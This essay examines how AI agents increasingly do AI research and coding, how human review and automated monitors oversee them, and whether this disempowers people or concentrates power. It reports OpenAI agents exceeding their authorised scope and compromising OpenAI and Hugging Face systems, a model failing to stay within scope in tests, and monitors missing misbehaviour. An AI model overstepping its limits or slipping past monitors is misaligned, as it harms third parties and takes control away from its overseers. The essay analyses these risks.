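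In September Anthropic published an index that comes closer to measuring who decides. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the index runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above.

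Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without a person. Anthropic compiled the index itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models for the ratings. The scale also does not specify how much the supervisor of an AL4 task does, so she might test the result for a day or glance at it for a minute.

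AI can change who is in control before it reaches AL5. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, made a related point in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It objected that the argument in an earlier Anthropic report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR also doubted surveys of staff, because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. That is a reason for caution about Anthropic's poll of 130 research employees, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI.

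People at Anthropic still choose most of the goals. In one project, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

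Human judgment may not remain better for long. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and had its models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

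OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work. In September the company said it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, even if the agent spends it on a dead end. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

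OpenAI's staff had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This evidence is self-reported too, but it fits engineers directing and correcting agents better than it fits either of the other two outcomes.

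### More code than people can read

Engineers who no longer write code can keep their authority by reviewing it. On most teams, a developer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it before the team merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

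He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Their main estimate is that using AI raised output by 46 percent and that changes across the whole company account for the rest of the increase. Some of their other methods gave smaller effects for AI.

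By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The table starts with 100 pull requests and applies the shares that He and colleagues report.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
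| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| Software reviewed it (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People were still reviewing, and they commented on more changes than before. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The executive's target counted only merged pull requests, so it could not show how many had gone unreviewed.

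The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so it may have gained more than most companies would.

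There is a simple reason for companies to cut human review. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a process:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*),

where *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If writing code takes 80 percent of the time and review takes 20 percent, agents that write ten times faster make the whole process 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times faster. Even if writing took no time at all, the process could be only five times faster. A company that wants more has to speed up review or do less of it. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck there.

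Some developers would remove people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code **must not** be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person must remain accountable at every step. Developers described more and larger pull requests, which the people submitting them did not always look after properly. This can tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip the code.

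Automated review is not necessarily worse than human review. At Anthropic, a version of Claude now reads every proposed code change. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on the company's website. But similar models may share blind spots, so the reviewing agent may overlook mistakes made by the agent that wrote the code.

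People can also supervise agents without reading everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of its coding agent let it act without approval in more than 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. A company can also check random samples. If 1 percent of changes had serious faults, a careful reviewer who read 300 random changes would find at least one fault about 95 percent of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that serious faults are rare. But even a 0.5 percent fault rate would leave 500 faulty changes in 100,000, and one faulty server was enough to cause Knight Capital's losses.

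Software increasingly decides which cases people see. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. The staff who set the monitors' rules can still affect all 30,000 agents at once. But if both monitors miss a kind of misbehaviour, it will probably not be in the 50 transcripts that people see.

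### Stopping the agents

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had acted outside their authorised scope and compromised both its own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then brought it back with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, after early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments.

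The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

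These decisions are good evidence that executives still controlled what OpenAI trained and sold, since they gave up a product launch in a very competitive industry. The incidents support the lost-control view because OpenAI's agents exceeded the limits it had set. OpenAI also found out after the harm to Hugging Face, so its first pause could only reduce the risk of another incident. The shelved release is more encouraging because OpenAI found the problem in testing, before the public could use the model.

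A pause may also have less effect than executives expect. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59.2 percent, but the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving their work to models outside the restrictions. The restriction could still have kept Astra secure, but it did little to slow the company's research overall.

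No executive controls the speed of the whole industry. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a company that stops alone mainly changes who is ahead. Chief executives may therefore all keep racing even if each would prefer to slow down, much as none of the trading firms in May 2010 chose the crash. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government regulation in September, but President Trump rejected new rules (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

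### Engineers who refuse or tell

Executives have usually needed their engineers' cooperation. Engineers can refuse an order or tell outsiders about it, which gives them some power even without formal authority. They could lose that power if AI agents did their work.

Early signs suggest that executives may need fewer engineers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from 2024. A third of organisations in its survey data expected AI to reduce their workforce over the coming year, with software engineering among the areas facing the largest expected cuts. But almost half expected little or no change, and young developers may have lost jobs for reasons other than AI. Managers may also need less help from engineers to carry out their own ideas. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting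 AI was associated with an 86 percent rise in managers' pull requests, compared with 27 to 42 percent for engineers at different levels. The study included only 42 managers, many of whom had probably written little code before.

None of the 80 or so people who worked on the reach of Musk's posts in 2023 is known to have refused, but people who knew about the reported boost talked to Platformer. Suppose each person who works on an order has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

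1 − (1 − 0.02)^*n*,

where *n* is the number of people. With 80 people it is 80 percent, and with three people and a group of agents it is 6 percent. In reality people influence one another, and a frightened team may all stay silent. Still, an executive with a secret has good reason to prefer a small team.

People also have to know what their colleagues are doing before they can object to it. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding the sessions where they could ask for it. An Anthropic employee said that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that Claude now does many of them. A researcher who no longer has to explain her project to a colleague is less likely to hear that it's a bad idea, even though Claude may well give faster and better help.

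Engineers do not always use their power well. Wu allegedly changed Two Sigma's models for his own benefit, and xAI blamed employees for two unauthorised changes to Grok. A company that lets fewer people change its systems has fewer people who can sabotage them. Engineers' interests can also differ from the public's, since many own shares in their employers and want them to grow.

A company could train an agent to refuse harmful orders, but it would also largely decide which orders count as harmful. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, so a company's model may not be an independent judge of its owner. However, agents leave detailed records that outsiders could inspect. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could learn and disclose some of what engineers can now, provided they are free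 to publish what they find.

Employees can still draw attention to a danger by resigning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Ghaffary says his departure added to public anxiety about AI in the days before several chief executives called for a slower pace. His accusation did not force any company to slow down, and Anthropic could presumably replace him. But he had seen the work from the inside, and a company that needs fewer employees will have fewer people who can give that kind of warning.

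## Is this disempowerment, concentration of power, or both?

A company that needs fewer engineers has less reason to listen to the ones who stay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about people in general. It argues that businesses and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's labour and thought, and that AI could remove this need. People would then slowly lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which the paper calls disempowerment.

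Other researchers worry more that AI will concentrate power in the hands of a few people. Most people lose power in both cases, but researchers disagree about whether anyone at the top keeps it.

### Why businesses and governments serve people

People influence the economy partly on purpose, for example by going on strike or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without trying matters more. A café tries to sell coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less, and businesses would have less reason to make what people like.

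Governments depend on people too. They tax workers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens. The comparison gives their argument some support, but oil does not always have that effect, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one. Even oil states need people for most jobs, so nobody has seen how a government would behave if it needed hardly anyone.

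None of this requires a power-seeking AI system. Each system could do what its owner asked while the economy as a whole became less and less responsive to people.

Competition would drive the change. An owner who insists that people check her AI's decisions may fall behind a rival who doesn't. If two companies start out the same size, and the careful one grows by 5 percent a year while its rival grows by 10 percent, the careful company has 28 percent of their combined business after 20 years and 9 percent after 50. Its owner still has her company, but her caution affects a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same thing to happen to decision-makers at all levels, including governments that compete with other governments. They quote research on competition between states which found that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

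The argument holds only if checking costs more than it saves. Where mistakes are expensive, as they were at Knight Capital, the careful company may grow faster. But some harms fall on people outside the company, and the owner earns nothing by avoiding those.

### Richer but less influential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well but direct a falling share of what happens. Suppose people direct 90 percent of an economy that produces 100 units of goods. AI then makes the economy ten times bigger, but people direct only 20 percent of it. They now have 200 units instead of 90, but they no longer decide what most of the economy is for.

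Something similar could happen to culture. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists there have better tools and reach more people than their ancestors did, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get necessities even though the economy is rich. For instance, AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making goods for customers who can no longer pay much.

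Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws finer distinctions. He writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but his terms also help describe slower changes and human rulers. *Domination* means that a person or system has illegitimate power over other people. A basketball coach's power over her players is legitimate, because she tells them how to train and where to play with their consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

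In these terms, extreme relative disempowerment would be disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and absolute disempowerment would involve both. A dictator who used AI to rule the world could dominate and incapacitate everyone else, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

### Power in a few hands

People who study concentration of power worry about cases like the dictator. Stead and Hobbs include the disempowerment of most people in their definition of extreme AI-driven concentration. In their definition, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise expects such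 concentration to leave almost everyone without political power.

Hadshar explains that leaders of large projects need many people and have to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A leader with a large enough AI workforce could get the work done without persuading them. Stead and Hobbs make the same point about heads of state, who have always relied on generals and senior officials who might turn against them.

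This is the same loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that the leverage passes to whoever commands the AI. They think the existing debate often focuses on this possibility, and they want it also to consider that people could hand a great deal of power to AI systems, at the expense of humans in general. Hadshar accepts that there is no clear line between the two outcomes and that many scenarios would involve some of each.

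Trading, moderation and advertising are cases of ordinary concentration of power, which people can still contest, and they are far from the extreme version. If Platformer's account is right, Musk had engineers multiply the reach of his own posts, which few people in history could have done. But users can leave X, and a court could order Google to announce changes to its advertising auctions.

### Would the owners keep control?

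*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that governments could lose their reason to look after citizens whose labour they no longer need. It treats this as a way for power to pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But if AI systems do what these people want, it is hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and of the top AI companies would lose power too.

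A critic made the case for owners in more detail in an online exchange with one of the paper's authors. The critic pointed out that shareholders already receive profits from companies they don't manage. If AI ran those companies, shareholders would presumably still get the profits, and they could change how the AI was used if they disliked the results. This assumes that AI systems are honest enough for owners to find out what they are doing, and that the systems don't acquire strong property rights of their own. The critic could see how people without capital might lose out, but thought something else would have to go wrong for everyone to lose out.

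The author agreed that companies could probably prevent AI systems from lying outright, but doubted that this would keep owners in charge. The author already had hardly any idea what the companies they held shares in were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. Competition makes the problem worse. A chief executive can close a department that she discovers is doing harm, but if every competitor is doing the same harm to keep up, closing it won't end the harm and may only lose her customers.

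The critic answered that shareholders seem content with this arrangement, since people happily buy shares in companies whose work they could not describe. They do, but this mainly shows that they trust the companies to make money. A shareholder who collects dividends without knowing where they come from can spend them as she likes, but she has little say in what the companies build. If all owners were in her position, they would be rich but relatively disempowered.

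Still, her ignorance is partly a choice. She could read the annual report, vote at the shareholders' meeting or sell. The critic's best point is that owners who ignore a company while it does well can intervene when it does badly, as Jane Street's partners did after their loss in July 2026. The best reply is that competition can make owners lose money by intervening, even when they understand what is wrong. The cautious trading firms that refused to use opaque models gave up profit in this way if the models earned more.

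Wealth alone does not protect its owners from losing power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. In that case one human elite replaced another, which is closer to what the critic expects than to disempowerment of everyone.

Competition also weakens as power becomes more concentrated. A company with the only advanced AI would have no rival to keep up with, so it could take as long as it liked to check its systems. Hadshar counts this among the possible benefits of concentration, but warns that the race to become that company could make everyone more reckless. Owners may therefore be most likely to lose control when a few companies or countries are competing closely, which describes the AI industry in 2026 better than a monopoly does.

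### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for overlooking that most people would have reasons to object long before they lost everything. In these accounts, he argues, each change makes the next more likely, and people hardly ever notice what is happening and push back.

Workers have often pushed back against automation. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that AI often threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations of displaced workers. He also expects results to differ from place to place. For example, the European Union has stronger protections for workers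 than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control of both AI and public debate. A disempowerment that is "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, would have to happen despite all these differences.

The criticism is fair, since Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict. But they do say that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest, which is a reason to expect resistance to fail eventually. Strikes would also lose their force if employers no longer needed the strikers. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His examples come from periods when employers still needed most workers, so they are a better guide to the early stages of automation than to the late stages.

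That makes timing important. Screenwriters can bargain over AI while studios still need their scripts, and might get nothing if they wait ten years. Resistance could also change who holds power without spreading it more widely. If an angry public persuaded a government to take over the AI companies, power might just pass from a few executives to a few officials.

### How both can happen at once

An invented example shows that people as a whole can lose influence while a few of them gain it. Suppose there are 100 units of influence over an industry. Designers start with 10 units, and everyone else has 90. The table compares this starting point with four later possibilities.

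| | Designers | Everyone else | Nobody | Designers' share of what people hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| Concentration only | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Lost control only | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10% |
| Both | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Both, and designers lose too | 8 | 2 | 90 | 80% |

The units in the "nobody" column concern outcomes that no person chose or can reliably change. In the row marked "both", they make up half the total, so people hold 50 units, down from 100. But designers have gone from 10 units to 30, and their share of what people hold has risen from 10 percent to 60 percent. Power has become more concentrated, and people have less of it overall.

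Everyone else has 20 units both in that row and in the row for concentration only. A user who has lost her say over what she sees online is equally badly off in either case, and she could not tell from her own experience which had happened. To find out, she would have to learn whether anyone at the company could give her what she wanted.

In the last row, designers hold 80 percent of the influence that people still have, but their total influence is lower than when they started. Similarly, an executive might look powerful compared with her employees and customers while losing control of the company's systems. Evidence that a few people have gained power relative to everyone else therefore does not show that they are in control.

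Real influence is much harder to measure, partly because it isn't always proportional to resources. Suppose three people own 49, 49 and 2 percent of a company, and a decision needs a majority of the shares. Any two of them can pass it, but none can pass it alone, so the person with 2 percent has as much voting power as either of the others.

Influence also overlaps. If an engineer and a compliance officer must both approve a new trading model, each can block it, so it makes little sense to say that each holds half. People may also have influence they don't use. Facebook's executives always controlled the weight of angry reactions, but until they set it to zero, an observer might have thought nobody controlled it. The total need not stay at 100 either, because a new technology can give people influence over things nobody could affect before.

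Kulveit and colleagues admit that disempowerment is hard to measure, partly because there is no outside standard to compare an economy or a government with. They suggest tracking simpler things, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These numbers would be useful warnings, but like TikTok's count of automated removals, they would not show who decides.

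### Where the three industries fit

Kulveit and colleagues mention trading and product recommendation among the few areas where people have already handed choices to algorithms. None of the cases, including these two, fits into a single row of the table, but they are closest to different rows.

Advertising is closest to concentration of power without disempowerment. Google's staff could raise prices by adjusting an auction, and Meta's executives decided how much revenue to give up to remove scams. The skewed audiences for job and housing advertisements would go in the "nobody" column because nobody chose them, but Meta reduced the skew in housing advertisements once a legal settlement required it to. So some influence that seems to belong to nobody is held by people who haven't tried to use it.

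In trading, automation has led to both. Inside a firm, researchers and managers gained the influence that traders lost, which is concentration of power. Between firms, outcomes such as the crash of May 2010 are mostly under nobody's control, which is disempowerment.

Ranking on social media is the clearest case of both disempowerment and concentration of power. Executives chose what the feeds rewarded, and users had almost no say. Yet Twitter could not explain its feed's political slant, and Facebook did not foresee how political parties would respond to its ranking weights. The parties' own choices contributed to the result, but no party could decide how angry the whole feed became.

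All three industries still need people as customers. A feed earns nothing if nobody looks at it, and advertisers pay to reach people who might buy something. Moderators and media buyers have lost some leverage because companies need less of their work, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but users have kept some because companies still need their attention. These industries are therefore evidence for the early part of the argument, in which workers lose influence, but they provide much less evidence about a world that could do without people altogether.

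### Why the diagnosis matters

If the main problem is concentration, the remedy is to limit what a few people can do with the systems they own. Hadshar suggests requiring companies to disclose what their AI can do and how they use it, protecting whistleblowers, and sharing the best AI widely where that is safe. In the three industries, similar limits might include announcing changes to an auction, letting users choose how a feed ranks posts, and requiring a second person to approve any change to a trading model.

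If the main problem is loss of control, companies need better ways to oversee their systems, such as tests for harms that show up slowly, tools that explain a model's behaviour, and off switches that work in time. When harm comes from many systems interacting, somebody also has to watch the whole market, since each company sees only its own part.

Better oversight alone can give a small group more power. In the table's "both" row, designers hold 30 units, everyone else holds 20 and nobody holds the other 50. If new tools let designers control those 50 too, designers hold 80 and everyone else still holds 20, which is the row for concentration only. For example, a social network that learned exactly what caused a political slant in its feed could remove the slant, but it could also choose a different one, with much more precision than before.

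Limits on owners have the opposite weakness, because they redistribute control among people without recovering the control that nobody has. If a law moved 20 units of control from designers to everyone else, designers would hold 10 and everyone else 40, but nobody would hold the remaining 50. Letting users vote on a feed's weights would not help much if neither they nor the engineers could predict what the new weights would do.

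It also matters who oversees AI companies. Hadshar warns that closer government supervision could stop executives from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens. Citizens would be less poor, but they would depend on the government for their income when it no longer depended on their taxes, so they would have to hope it kept paying.

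Kulveit and colleagues regard laws that require human oversight as mostly a stopgap. The more such a law costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind countries that don't. They think international coordination could help, but say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

A few measures address both problems, including audits that look for hidden goals in AI systems. An auditor may discover that an executive has secretly trained a system to favour him, or that training has given it a goal nobody intended. Hadshar considers such audits promising for this reason, although they only work if the auditor has enough access and does not answer to the executive.

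Outsiders can also set a target and make a company meet it, as in Meta's settlement over housing advertisements. The company's engineers became better at controlling who saw the advertisements, and the settlement limited what they could do with that control. When such supervision ends, the company keeps the tools but no longer has to meet the target.
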